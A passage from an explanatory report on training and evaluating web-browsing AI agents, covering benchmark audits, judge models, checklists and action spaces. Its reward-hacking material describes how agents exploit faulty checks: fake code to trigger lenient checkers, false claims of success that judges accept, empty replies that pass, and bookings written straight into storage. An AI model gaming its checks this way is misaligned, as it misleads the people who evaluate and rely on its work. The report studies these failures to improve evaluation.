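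Only someone with access to the database can fully test the last two conditions. An outsider could search again after the booking, but the fares might have changed, and the search page might not list every fare. The traveller's account would show a cancelled trip but not a duplicate booking made as a guest.

The other conditions are easier to check from outside, because the trainer can read the receipt and the traffic between the browser and the site. ClawBench, for example, intercepts the final request before it reaches the site, so nobody has to buy the ticket. But the request shows only what the agent tried to book, not whether the airline would have accepted it. On a live site, a trainer can therefore check reasonably well that the agent chose the right date, but has no good way to check that it found the lowest fare or avoided unwanted side effects.

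### Replicas that expose their state

Replicas remove most of these obstacles. Garg, Caples and colleagues built *REAL*, a set of 112 tasks on copies of 11 websites, including United's, Airbnb's and Amazon's. Each copy keeps its state in the browser's local storage, which is data that a website saves on the user's machine. For tasks that change something, a program checks the changes in storage against a list of required values, and every value must match exactly. For tasks that ask for information, a judge model, meaning a language model, grades the attempt. Some tasks require both checks.

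Prices, dates and stock never change on these copies, so the cheapest flight is the same on every attempt. More than half of the tasks also have checks for intermediate steps, which could be used to give the partial credit that Amazon recommends.

People given three minutes per task passed 96 percent of the time. This suggests the checks rarely reject correct work, at least when people do it in the usual way. The best AI model in the comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 41 percent. The copy of United's site was one of the two hardest for the models.

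The design has two weaknesses as a source of rewards. The check covers only the values its author listed, so an unwanted change elsewhere could pass. The storage is also inside the browser that the agent controls. Garg and colleagues let agents use a low-level interface that can run code in the page, so an agent could in principle use it to write a finished booking into the storage without filling in the form. Anyone training on the copies would need to prevent this or keep the records on a separate server.

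### What audits of WebArena found

*WebArena* has had the most scrutiny, and auditors have found errors in its tasks, stored answers and checks. *VisualAgentBench* (2024) selected 165 of the 812 tasks for a shorter version, WebArena-Lite, and corrected 39 of them. One question asked for a shop's three most common search terms, and the third term in the stored answer was wrong. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reviewed 229 tasks and found faults in 134, of which 75 had errors in the task or its answer and 59 had problems with the evaluation. A common fault was requiring an exact match without telling the agent to return only the answer.

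Some errors pass work that should fail. Zhu and colleagues found that faulty text matching made agents' performance on *WebArena* look 5.2 percent better than it was. For instance, a rule that only looks for certain words can pass an agent that lists every possible answer.

More of the evidence concerns correct work that the checks rejected. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks in four configurations and reviewed the runs the program had failed. In one configuration, the program accepted 43 runs and the reviewers accepted 57. The review added 9 to 14 successes per configuration, which raised the success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The program had rejected correct answers in the wrong format, missed some successful changes to the site, and failed agents that reached the right result but ended the attempt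 in the wrong way.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 recorded failures from five tests and judged 15.3 percent of the verdicts wrong. This figure includes tasks that were impossible because of a broken website or machine. For *WebArena*, 5 of 23 recorded failures were really successes. For WorkArena, whose checks read records in the business software, the auditors found no wrong verdicts among 24. The samples are small, so the true rates could range from about 10 to 42 percent for *WebArena* and from 0 to 14 percent for WorkArena.

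The difference is a reason to check records instead of text, but a check that reads records can still reject a correct solution. OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks, inspects the final state of the machine, yet in 8 of the 57 failures audited, its checks had rejected valid solutions. The designers had not anticipated every way of doing the task. A flight check has the same flaw if it stores only one of two $212 flights as the correct answer.

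The reviewers in both audits examined only failures, so they would have missed any false passes, and the corrected scores may be somewhat too high. *cotomi Act* (2026) reports both false passes and false failures, and its developers had three people recheck every automatic verdict.

A later audit of all 812 tasks, *WebArena Verified*, repaired many of the faults. It clarified vague instructions, replaced keyword searches with stricter comparisons, and added database checks for tasks that change something. The audit reduced the number of attempts wrongly marked as failures by about 11 percent for the one agent tested. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena Verified* documentation, agents must also return a status code. "Not found" and "permission denied" have separate codes, whereas the original test expected "N/A" for any impossible task.

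### What wrong verdicts do to training

Suppose a check passes a failed attempt with probability α and fails a successful one with probability β. An agent with a true success rate of p then earns an average reward of

α + (1 − α − β)p

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.20, an improvement from 30 to 50 percent in true success raises the average reward from 0.275 to 0.425, a gain of 0.15 instead of 0.20. Random errors of this size are tolerable because they slow learning but don't change its direction.

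Errors that follow a pattern are more harmful, because the agent can learn the pattern. If a check rejects correct answers that contain extra words, training teaches the agent to give short answers, which raises its score without making it better at using websites. Qi and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both tested their agents on WebArena-Lite, so some of the improvement they measured may have come from learning the expected format. Most of it probably didn't, since Wei and colleagues' larger model gained 36 points, several times the gap that Gan and colleagues found. However, a small untrained model may lose more points to formatting than GPT-5.5 does.

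### Comparing whole databases

The airline tasks in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contain an error that an agent could exploit. The agent calls functions instead of using a browser, for example to search for direct flights or book a reservation, and exchanges messages with a customer played by a language model. It must also follow the airline's written rules. There are 50 tasks, and the database holds 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

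The reward is the product of two scores, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the final database is identical to a stored solution, and the second is 1 only if the agent's messages contain all the required information. Because the first score compares the whole database, any additional change to it makes the reward 0.

The method works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. If the instructions don't say how the customer wants to pay, the simulated customer may choose different cards in different attempts, and the final database will depend on that choice. Yao and colleagues therefore ran trial conversations and rewrote the instructions until they found no more ambiguity.

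Some of the tasks ask for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The database should then stay unchanged, which is also the result if an agent does nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty replies passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed about 35 percent. Training on this reward could produce an agent that does nothing, much as Gur and colleagues' early agent learned to press "submit" at once. The flight booking would have the same problem on a day when every nonstop flight costs more than $250. The check would have to require the agent to report that no flight qualifies, as well as leave the database unchanged.

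The checks on the airline tasks also reject some good work. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined the full records of attempts and found that the test understated by nearly 50 percent how often leading agents succeeded five times out of five. The cause was errors in the tasks and ambiguities that repeated trials had evidently failed to remove.

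### Requests that leave things out

A check can only be as clear as the request. A program could check Amazon's vague example, "Buy a shirt", by accepting any order for a shirt, but an agent would then earn full reward for buying the first shirt it saw. The more specific version sets the colour, material and size and asks for the lowest price. Few purchases pass that check, and the agent has to search, filter and compare prices over several pages to find one.

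Developers can write thousands of detailed requests for training, but even test designers sometimes leave out details. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) found ambiguously framed tasks in WebVoyager, one of the tests Yang and colleagues used to measure their agent.

The flight request is more precise than most, but it still leaves out things a traveller may care about. Suppose the $212 flight leaves at 5:30 a.m. and can't be refunded, while a $219 flight leaves at 9:00 a.m. and can. Many people would pay the extra $7. The check gives a score of 1 for the early flight and 0 for the later one, so training would teach the agent to ignore departure times and refund rules whenever the request doesn't mention them.

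A developer could add a hidden condition to the check, such as a departure after 7:00. An agent that followed the instruction would then fail for a reason it could not have known. Over many tasks it might learn to avoid very early flights, but this would be wrong for a traveller who just wanted the lowest fare. Putting the preference in the instruction makes the check fair again, but the agent then trains on requests that are more complete than the ones people write.

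### Asking the traveller

The agent could describe both flights and ask the traveller to choose. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) divides the hidden state in *τ-bench* into the database and the customer's situation and wishes. A question can reveal the customer's wishes just as a search reveals available flights. The check can stay exact because the simulated customer's instructions contain the preference and the stored solution reflects it. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) applies the same idea to 1,000 tasks in which the agent builds a form for the user to fill in, and the final database must still match exactly.

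Asking questions makes training harder, though. Somebody has to answer the agent in thousands of attempts, so developers use a language model as the customer, and its mistakes cause errors in the reward. *SEATauBench* (2026) separately labels the simulated user's mistakes that wrongly help the agent and those that hinder it. Some simulated users also supply details that aren't in their instructions. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, the simulated customer approved the agent's recommended lamp without checking that it had the right features.

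The developer also has to decide how much each question should reduce the agent's reward. Without a penalty, the agent can ask about everything. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, each question subtracts c, and the agent always succeeds once it has the answer. If its best guess is right with probability g, asking gives a higher expected reward only when 1 − c is greater than g. For example, if 70 percent of travellers would take the cheapest flight at any hour, the agent should ask only if c is less than 0.3. The right value of c depends on how much people dislike being interrupted, which airline databases don't record. *τ-bench* limits questions only indirectly, by allowing at most 30 actions per task, including messages.

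In most browser tasks, the agent has no one to ask. *WebArena* and *REAL* give it the whole instruction at the start, and asking a question uses up a step without getting an answer. Training on such tasks therefore rewards guessing. *MUA-RL* (2025) instead includes a user during reinforcement learning.

Even with a user present, the final database doesn't show whether the agent asked the user before acting. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can earn full reward even if it breaks the shop's rules by processing a return the customer never confirmed. Likewise, an agent that buys the 5:30 flight without asking the traveller leaves the same reservation as one that first explains the refund rules and gets the traveller's consent. A program could check that the agent sent a message before paying, but judging whether the message explained the choice clearly would take a person or a judge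 model.

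## Can another model judge success instead?

On a live site, a trainer can't inspect the site's database, and writing a separate program to check each of thousands of tasks would take too long. Projects that train on live sites therefore use judge models. The same prompt can work for flights, recipes and shoes, and the verdicts are cheap. In a typical training run, Yang and colleagues used 43,200 verdicts from GPT-4.1, which cost about $545 in total, or a little over a cent each.

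A judge model works from a recording of the attempt. If the recording leaves something out, or the judge misreads it, the agent gets the wrong reward.

### What a judge sees

Yang and colleagues gave their judge the instruction, the agent's final answer, recent screenshots, and the list of actions with the browser's short message after each one. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compare three other judges that use different evidence. The standard judge for the WebVoyager test receives the final answer and up to 30 screenshots, but not the actions. WebJudge, the standard judge for Online-Mind2Web, uses the actions and at most five screenshots that it rated relevant, but not the final answer. Their own judge, the Universal Verifier, writes a checklist for the task and picks the most relevant screenshots for each item.

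Each selection can miss something. In the flight booking, the list of fares may appear in only one or two of 25 screenshots. A judge that receives the last few will see the confirmation page but can't tell whether the agent passed over a cheaper nonstop flight. Even a complete set of screenshots omits whatever never appeared on the screen, such as a duplicate booking. *VeriCUA* (2026) argues that judges must therefore gather more evidence by using the site or program themselves.

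Showing the judge more of the recording doesn't always help. Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation*, found that including the list of actions made the judge's verdicts too generous and made them agree less with people's. If the list showed that the agent had typed "New York", the judge often assumed that the text had ended up in the right box. The page address was more useful, because travel sites often put the city and dates in it.

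### The arithmetic of wrong verdicts

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and 10 succeed. A judge that passes 90 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures will pass 9 successes and 9 failures, so half of the rewarded attempts are failures. That share depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds.

| Agent's true success rate | Successes passed, per 1,000 attempts | Failures passed, per 1,000 attempts | Failures among rewarded attempts |
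|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 92% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 21% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 10% |

This is a serious problem for methods that imitate only the attempts the judge passed, since at a 10 percent success rate half of their examples are wrong. GRPO also uses the attempts the judge failed, and the judge's mistakes affect it much less.

As with program checks, the average reward is f + (t − f)p, where t is the judge's pass rate for successes, f its pass rate for failures and p the agent's true success rate. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out the effect on GRPO. On average, the advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by

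(t − f) / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the average reward. When p is 0.1, a perfect judge gives a gap of 1 / 0.3, or 3.33. The imperfect judge, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, gives 0.8 / 0.384, or 2.08. Successes average +1.87 and failures −0.21. The signal is about 60 percent as strong as it would be with a perfect judge, even though half of the rewarded attempts are failures.

If t equals f, the verdicts contain no information, and if t is below f, training makes the agent worse. Rad and colleagues confirmed this by randomly flipping test results while training a small model to write programs. Their theory also predicts that if t is above f, random errors slow learning but don't change the final result.

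That prediction is somewhat optimistic for real training runs, which stop after a fixed time. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that random errors mostly slow learning but can also lower the final score. In Rad and colleagues' own experiment, the model's final score was 20.8 without errors. With t − f at 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were successes marked as failures and 14.6 when most were failures marked as successes. In another of the surveyed studies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30 percent of rewards were flipped, although t − f was still 0.4.

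A developer can partly correct for random errors by having people label a small sample and estimating t and f from it. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) did this for two small models on programming problems. Accuracy rose from 9.0 to 10.5 percent for one model but only from 8.6 to 8.7 percent for the other.

### How often judges agree with people

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts label 1,302 attempts by four models on five sets of web tasks, then compared the labels with the verdicts of 12 judges. No judge reached 70 percent precision, meaning that more than 30 percent of the attempts each judge passed were failures according to the experts. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, reached 69.8 percent and passed 83.1 percent of the attempts the experts considered successful.

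The tests' own program checks had a higher precision of 83.8 percent but recognized only 55.9 percent of the successes. One cause was strict answer matching, which the audits of *WebArena* also found. For the GPT-4o-based agent, the experts counted 42.3 percent of *WebArena* attempts as successes, compared with 25.6 percent for the program checks and 50.0 percent for the GPT-4o judge.

Lù and colleagues conclude that judges' low precision severely limits their use in training. That conclusion is convincing for imitation but less so for GRPO. The experts' labels suggest roughly a quarter of attempts succeeded. If so, the GPT-4o judge passed about 12 percent of failures, which makes t − f about 0.71. The same calculation gives about 0.52 for the program checks, because they rejected many successes. If all the errors were random, the judge would be at least as good a source of rewards as the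 program checks.

Many of the errors were systematic, however. In one task, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent put Cocoa Puffs in the cart, reported this and stopped without buying it, but the judge counted the attempt as a purchase. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the attempt, so an agent trained on this judge's verdicts could learn to write such false claims.

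Newer judges make fewer of these mistakes. Rosset and colleagues tested the three judges on 106 attempts, labelled by outside annotators, at Online-Mind2Web tasks. The last column of the table applies each judge's pass rates to an agent that succeeds 10 percent of the time.

| Judge and model | Successes passed (t) | Failures passed (f) | t − f | Failures among rewarded attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
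| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 88% | 60% | 0.28 | 86% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 82% | 28% | 0.54 | 75% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 88% | 40% | 0.48 | 80% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 71% | 26% | 0.45 | 77% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 69% | 8% | 0.61 | 51% |

The Universal Verifier passes far fewer failures than the others, but it rejects nearly a third of the successes. That is probably a good trade, given Gupta and Joshi's evidence that wrongly passed failures do more damage than wrongly rejected successes. Rosset and colleagues credit the design of their judge for the improvement and call the effect of a newer model modest. But the newer model nearly doubled t − f for WebVoyager's judge, so the model seems to matter too. The rates are rough, because the figures imply that only about 17 of the 106 attempts were successes.

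People disagree about success as well. The Universal Verifier agreed with the annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 attempts that Lù and colleagues' experts had labelled as successes, and disputed 8 of those labels. Some disagreements come from how strictly people read the request. If the user asks for a table through one booking service and the agent reserves it through another, some people would accept the result and others would not.

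### Reward hacking

The formula f + (t − f)p treats f as fixed. If a behavior makes a false pass more likely, training will reinforce that behavior, and f will rise. The agent can then increase its reward while p stays the same or falls.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a checker to see how the errors affected training. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers written in a certain format also delayed it, until the models learned to avoid that format. Accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the checker accepted near misses, it was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50, and the models stopped improving.

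In another version, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The models began to write fake computer code with an arbitrary number as its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct checker. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent rather than collapsing, because a model can start with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker passed few wrong answers at the start, so testing a judge before training may not reveal the danger.

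A model that judges flight bookings could fail in similar ways. If it often overlooks a date that is one day off, training would do little to teach the agent to pick 12 March instead of 13 March. If it relies on the agent's final message, the agent may learn to report a booking without making one, which is worse because the agent then no longer tries to book the flight.

When Yang and colleagues used an untrained 8-billion-parameter model as the judge, the agent's reward in training rose higher than with GPT-4.1 as the judge, but its success rate on Online-Mind2Web was much lower. They call this reward hacking.

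They then trained a model of the same size to judge better. They collected 12,500 varied attempts, had GPT-4.1 write a verdict and reasons for each, and trained the smaller model to reproduce both. An agent trained with this distilled judge averaged 68.3 percent on the three live-site tests, compared with 68.4 percent when GPT-4.1 was the judge. A small judge can therefore be good enough for training, and it avoids the $545 bill for GPT-4.1 in each later run.

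The distilled judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8 percent of 500 new attempts. That figure measures agreement with another model, not with people, so it doesn't count mistakes the small judge learned from GPT-4.1. WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web use judge models as standard, so the test scores also come from models. Rosset and colleagues found that WebVoyager's judge passed 90.6 percent of attempts by an agent based on GPT-5, while the Universal Verifier passed 71.0 percent. A separate judge can expose reward hacking, as it did with the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, but it will miss errors that both judges share. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models were worth only about two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

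A judge can also get worse as the agent improves, because wrong attempts become more convincing. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker with no reference answer rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a strong one. Developers would therefore need people to check fresh samples throughout training.

The most direct defence is to give the judge evidence that the agent didn't write. The Universal Verifier scores an attempt with and without screenshots, and gives the screenshots priority over the agent's claims. Other judges can gather evidence themselves after the attempt. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) describes Agentic Reward Modeling, in which the judge inspects the computer without changing anything, which raised its accuracy on a set of desktop tasks from 84.7 to 92.9 percent. On an airline's site, such a judge could check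 the traveller's account for the booking, and might also notice a cancelled trip.

### Checklists instead of one verdict

A judge can also answer several narrow questions instead of one broad one. For the flight booking, it could check the airports, the date, the number of stops, the total price, whether any qualifying flight was cheaper, and whether the payment went through. *CM2* (2026), which uses checklists to train agents that call software tools, argues that yes-or-no questions with stated evidence give steadier verdicts than open-ended scores.

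In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested a model judge on long tasks that involve several live sites. Each task has a checklist of 3 to 12 items, and the judge considers each item separately, using all the screenshots and actions. An attempt succeeds only if it satisfies every item. They compared the verdicts of this judge and of WebJudge with people's labels on 120 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6.

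| Method | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict (WebJudge) | 75.2% | 0.508 |
| Checklist, all items required | 92.6% | 0.849 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Chance agreement here was about 50 percent. Kappa was about 0.5 for the overall verdict and about 0.85 for the checklist.

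The comparison probably favours the checklist, because the annotators rated the same items as the checklist judge, while WebJudge had to match their ratings with a single verdict about the whole task. The two methods also used different screenshots. Still, the checklist's advantage is large, and Rosset and colleagues found a similar one when their annotators gave a separate verdict on the whole attempt. Agreement with those verdicts, measured by kappa, was 0.58 for the Universal Verifier and 0.26 for WebJudge with its usual model.

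A bad checklist can introduce errors. Rosset and colleagues found that language models often add requirements the user never mentioned, such as a window seat in the flight example. Items can also overlap, so the agent loses points several times for one early mistake. If the judge writes the checklist after seeing the attempt, it tends to tailor the items to what the agent did. Rosset and colleagues therefore write the checklist from the instruction alone and mark some items as conditional. For example, "report that no flight qualifies" would apply only if every nonstop flight cost $250 or more.

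The judge may be unable to settle some items from the recording, and *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) lets it abstain on these. For the flight booking, "no cheaper qualifying flight" would often be one of them, since the agent may never have scrolled through the whole list.

### Partial credit in training

A checklist also produces a score between 0 and 1, which could provide a learning signal when every attempt in a group fails. Jang and colleagues suggest using it for reinforcement learning but leave this to future work.

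The closest test on booking sites used imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Logeswaran and colleagues collected 150,000 attempts by large models on popular websites and had judges check each constraint in the instruction, such as the city, the dates and the number of guests. About 16,000 attempts met every constraint, but about 65,000 made some measurable progress. The researchers cut each of these off at the point where it first met the most constraints. If the agent had stopped too early, they rewrote the instruction to ask only for what it had done.

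They then trained models on different selections of this data and tested them on 120 travel-booking tasks. A model trained only on complete successes finished 25.0 percent of the tasks, and one trained on the partial successes finished 29.9 percent. A model trained on all the attempts finished 29.4 percent, so most of the gain may have come from having more data. With 120 tasks, even the difference of about five points could be chance.

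Reinforcement learning trials give more encouraging results, though mostly outside the browser. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) rewards intermediate goals and updates them as the agent improves. In successful attempts, it rewards only the steps that reach one of these goals, so pointless clicks get no reward. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* reports that this method roughly doubled success on hard tasks. It also reports that GUI-Shepherd, a 2025 system in which a separate model scores every step, gained 7.7 percentage points on AndroidWorld, a test on phone apps.

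A model that scores every step may lack the context to judge it correctly. *ClawGUI* (2026) gives its step judge the screens before and after each action, along with the earlier actions, and asks whether the action helped. But if the task is to find the cheapest flight, clicking on a $212 flight is right only if no earlier page showed a cheaper one, and the two screenshots may not show that. *StainFlow* (2026) notes that judges limited to local context tend to misjudge such steps, and that reviewing the whole attempt to judge each step takes a lot of computation.

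The quality of the checklist matters too. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), which trained programming agents, checklists written by a relatively weak model gave a poorer signal than ordinary program tests. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) used checklists written by experts. Its researchers inspected a sample of attempts from before and after training and found no general loss of quality from reward hacking. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because the inspection was informal and the tasks did not involve browsing.

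A checklist score still only approximates what the user wants. If the six flight items count equally, an agent that does everything except pay scores 5/6, and so does an agent whose only mistake is booking 13 March, even though it has spent $212 of the traveller's money on the wrong flight. Developers can separate the two cases by adding items that subtract points, as *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* does. Rosset and colleagues also deduct points for unrequested side effects, according to their severity.

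## How large is the action space of a browser?

The number of actions a web agent can take at each step partly determines how hard it is to find a sequence of actions that completes a task. When people disagree about this number, it is often because some count only the types of action, such as clicking and typing, while others count every combination of a type with its arguments, such as the point to click or the text to type.

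### Thirteen tools and their arguments

The table lists the 13 tools that Yang and colleagues gave their agent. The last column gives the number of choices for each tool in a browser window of 1280 by 720 pixels, which has 921,600 points.

| Tool | What the agent must specify | Possible choices |
|---|---|---|
| Click | A point, one of three mouse buttons, single or double click | 5.5 million |
| Hover | A point | 921,600 |
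| Drag | A starting point and an end point | About 850 billion |
| Write | Text | No practical limit |
| Press keys | One or more keys | No practical limit |
| Scroll | A direction and a distance | A few useful ones |
| Open an address | A web address | No practical limit |
| Wait | A number of seconds | A few useful ones |
| Switch tab | A tab number | One per open tab |
| Go back, open a tab, close a tab | Nothing | One each |
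| Done | The final answer | No practical limit |

Counting pixels overstates the size of the action space, because most points are interchangeable. If the "Search" button measures 100 by 40 pixels, clicking any of 4,000 points will press it, and a random click will hit it about once in 230 tries. That is close to the odds of picking it at random from a list of 200 page elements. Smaller targets are harder to hit, and a random click would land on a 16-by-16-pixel checkbox about once in 3,600 tries.

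Text is a bigger problem for an agent that acts at random. If it typed six random letters, it would produce "Boston" about once in 309 million tries. Liu and colleagues avoided this in 2018 by letting their agent type only words or phrases copied from the instruction. The flight instruction has 14 words, so it contains 14 × 15 / 2 = 105 such strings. However, only 40 of the 80 public MiniWoB exercises could be done under this restriction. For example, the agent could not enter the passenger's name on the flight booking unless the instruction included it.

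### Coordinates, numbered elements and code

Developers can also change the size of the action space by changing how the agent expresses an action. There are three main designs.

| Design | How the agent presses "Search" | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinates | Click at (912, 388) | Works on anything visible, including maps and programs outside the browser | The agent has to aim, and can miss small targets |
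| Numbered elements | Click element 47 | A short list of choices and no aiming | Depends on page code that identifies the elements; the numbers can go out of date when the page changes |
| Written code | Run a program that finds the button and presses it | Can combine many steps, with loops and comparisons, in one decision | Unlimited possible programs, and several actions may run before the agent sees the result |

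The best design depends on the model. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TIMEWARP*, tested one 8-billion-parameter model on imitations of encyclopedia, news and shopping sites. It completed 24.3 percent of tasks when it read the page code and 0.6 percent when it saw plain screenshots. With numbers drawn on the elements in the screenshot, it completed 2.6 to 21.4 percent, depending on the version of the site. These settings differ in what the agent sees, so the results can't isolate the effect of the action format. Coordinates can still work, since Yang and colleagues' agent, which is half the size and uses screenshots and coordinates, does well on live sites after training.

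Some agents combine the designs. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes computer-use models from a Shanghai company whose web agents can click either a listed element or a point on the screen. The developers also tested how much of browsing could be reduced to choosing from a list. They gave their 9-billion-parameter model a small extra component that picks an operation and a control on the current page, while the full model still writes any text.

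In the faster of two versions, 31 percent of actions came straight from the list. The average time per task fell from 617 to 267 seconds on 320 tasks that the agents could complete. Success on the full set of 812 tasks fell from 64.2 to 60.6 percent. A finite list can therefore handle many routine clicks with a modest loss of reliability, but most actions in this test still needed the full model.

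There is less evidence about agents that act by writing code. The agents in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) write Python, but their commands still click at screen coordinates, so their code is mostly another notation for the first design. A program that works on the page itself could read every fare, find the cheapest nonstop flight and select it in a single decision, but the agent wouldn't see the page between steps. Yang and colleagues found that clicking errors were more likely when their agent issued several commands before looking at the page again.

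### The odds of finding a booking by chance

Suppose that every page has 200 clickable elements and that exactly one ten-step path completes the booking. An agent that chooses at random has a 1 in 200 chance of being right at each step, so its chance of completing the task is

(1/200)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10²³

A model that picks the right action 90 percent of the time completes a task requiring ten correct actions in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The next table gives the results for other accuracies. Its last column matters for training because a group of attempts that all fail provides no training signal for GRPO.

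| Right action at each step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 20 steps | At least one success in 8 ten-step attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (random) | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 10⁴⁶ | Practically never |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 0.08% | 20% |
| 80% | 11% | 1.2% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 97% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | More than 99% |

Reinforcement learning can therefore help a model that isn't very reliable, but the model must already be far better than random. Wei and colleagues' larger model completed 8.5 percent of its tasks before any training on web tasks. If those tasks took ten steps each, it chose correctly about 78 percent of the time per step. Its final score of 44.8 percent corresponds to about 92 percent per step. By this rough estimate, pretraining had already removed nearly all the wrong choices, and the later training removed about two-thirds of the mistakes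 that remained.

The calculation makes three simplifications. The first is that only one path works. In practice, the agent could fill in the origin, destination, trip type and date in any of 24 orders. This hardly matters for random search, since the odds improve only to about 1 in 4 × 10²¹. It matters more when researchers measure a trained model against a recorded path, because they may count a valid alternative as a mistake.

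The calculation also treats the steps as independent. An agent that gets nine of the ten steps right every time but can never operate the calendar has an average accuracy of 90 percent, yet it never books the flight. If its mistakes are instead concentrated in a few unusual tasks, it will succeed much more than 35 percent of the time.

Finally, the calculation does not account for recovery from mistakes. If the agent notices and fixes half of its mistakes, its effective accuracy rises from 90 to 95 percent and its success rate from 35 to 60 percent. *NorthCUA Technical Report* describes an agent that had to find a shop's best-selling brand for the first quarter of 2022. It tried to select "Quarter" from a menu that offered only day, month and year. After opening the menu to see what had gone wrong, it chose "Month", entered 1 January and 31 March as the dates, and found the right answer.

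Results from the same project's 9-billion-parameter model suggest how much these simplifications matter. Before reinforcement learning, the model chose the same operation and target as the recorded example in 85 percent of test decisions. If every step had to match, that rate would imply success on about 20 percent of ten-step tasks, but the model completed 64.2 percent of the tasks in *WebArena Verified*. The two tests used different data, so the comparison is loose, but a gap this large probably means many departures from the recorded path were harmless or repairable.

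The model matched the recorded action exactly, including any text, in only 65 percent of decisions. Some of the mismatches may have been equally good search terms, but the result suggests that after the model has chosen what to do and where, many of the remaining disagreements are over arguments.

Amazon calls the action spaces of web tasks "huge", which is accurate for an agent that starts with no knowledge of websites. A browser's few inputs make the task manageable only when the agent uses a model that already rules out nearly all possible actions.

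### How much a model already rules out

In early experiments without that knowledge, Gur and colleagues' agent never completed the flight form until its designers gave it extra help. Imitation did not always solve the problem. In one of Liu and colleagues' exercises, the agent had to tick between 5 and 12 named checkboxes and then press "Submit". An agent trained on ten demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning succeeded 0 percent of the time. It often pressed "Submit" too early, probably because every demonstration included that click while the boxes varied.

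With the same number of demonstrations, an agent that used them only as outlines to limit its exploration succeeded 84 percent of the time. The outlines worked by removing choices; leaving five candidates at each of ten steps, for example, cuts the number of possible paths from 10²³ to about ten million. The method still failed on some long tasks, including one that required the same action on every matching social media post.

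A pretrained language model can make similar guesses without an outline for each task. Amazon found that extra training on only mathematics and programming improved a model's results on Amazon's internal web tests. In one example, the model had to find a shop's customer reviews. The original model tended to keep scrolling and then give up, while the one with extra training was more likely to work out that the reviews were under "Marketing" and then "User Content". Amazon reports only relative gains on its own tests, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. But the example is plausible, because working out where a page is likely to be rules out many clicks at once.

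After choosing an element, an agent that uses coordinates still has to predict a point inside it. Researchers usually measure this by click accuracy, which *UI-Zoomer* (2026) defines as the share of predictions that fall inside the box around the target. A 27-billion-parameter model in *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reached 97.5 percent on ScreenSpot-V2, which tests ordinary phone, desktop and web screens. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses high-resolution screens of professional software with small, crowded controls, it reached 76.6 percent, or 81.5 percent when it could zoom in.

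Newer models do better on ScreenSpot-Pro, the harder test. In *NorthCUA Technical Report*, the largest NorthCUA model scored 93.3 percent without zooming, compared with 88.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 80.0 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The largest NorthCUA model hit 92.1 percent of targets less than 16 pixels wide or tall, while the smallest hit 53.4 percent.

These averages hide some weaknesses. *ScreenHaystack* (2026) moved targets around the screen and found that accuracy can drop sharply in certain areas, even when the target is obvious. Agents also sometimes click when the requested item isn't on the screen. The largest NorthCUA model correctly declined to give a location in 76 percent of these cases. If the $212 flight has sold out, an agent looking for its "Select" button might click on another flight.

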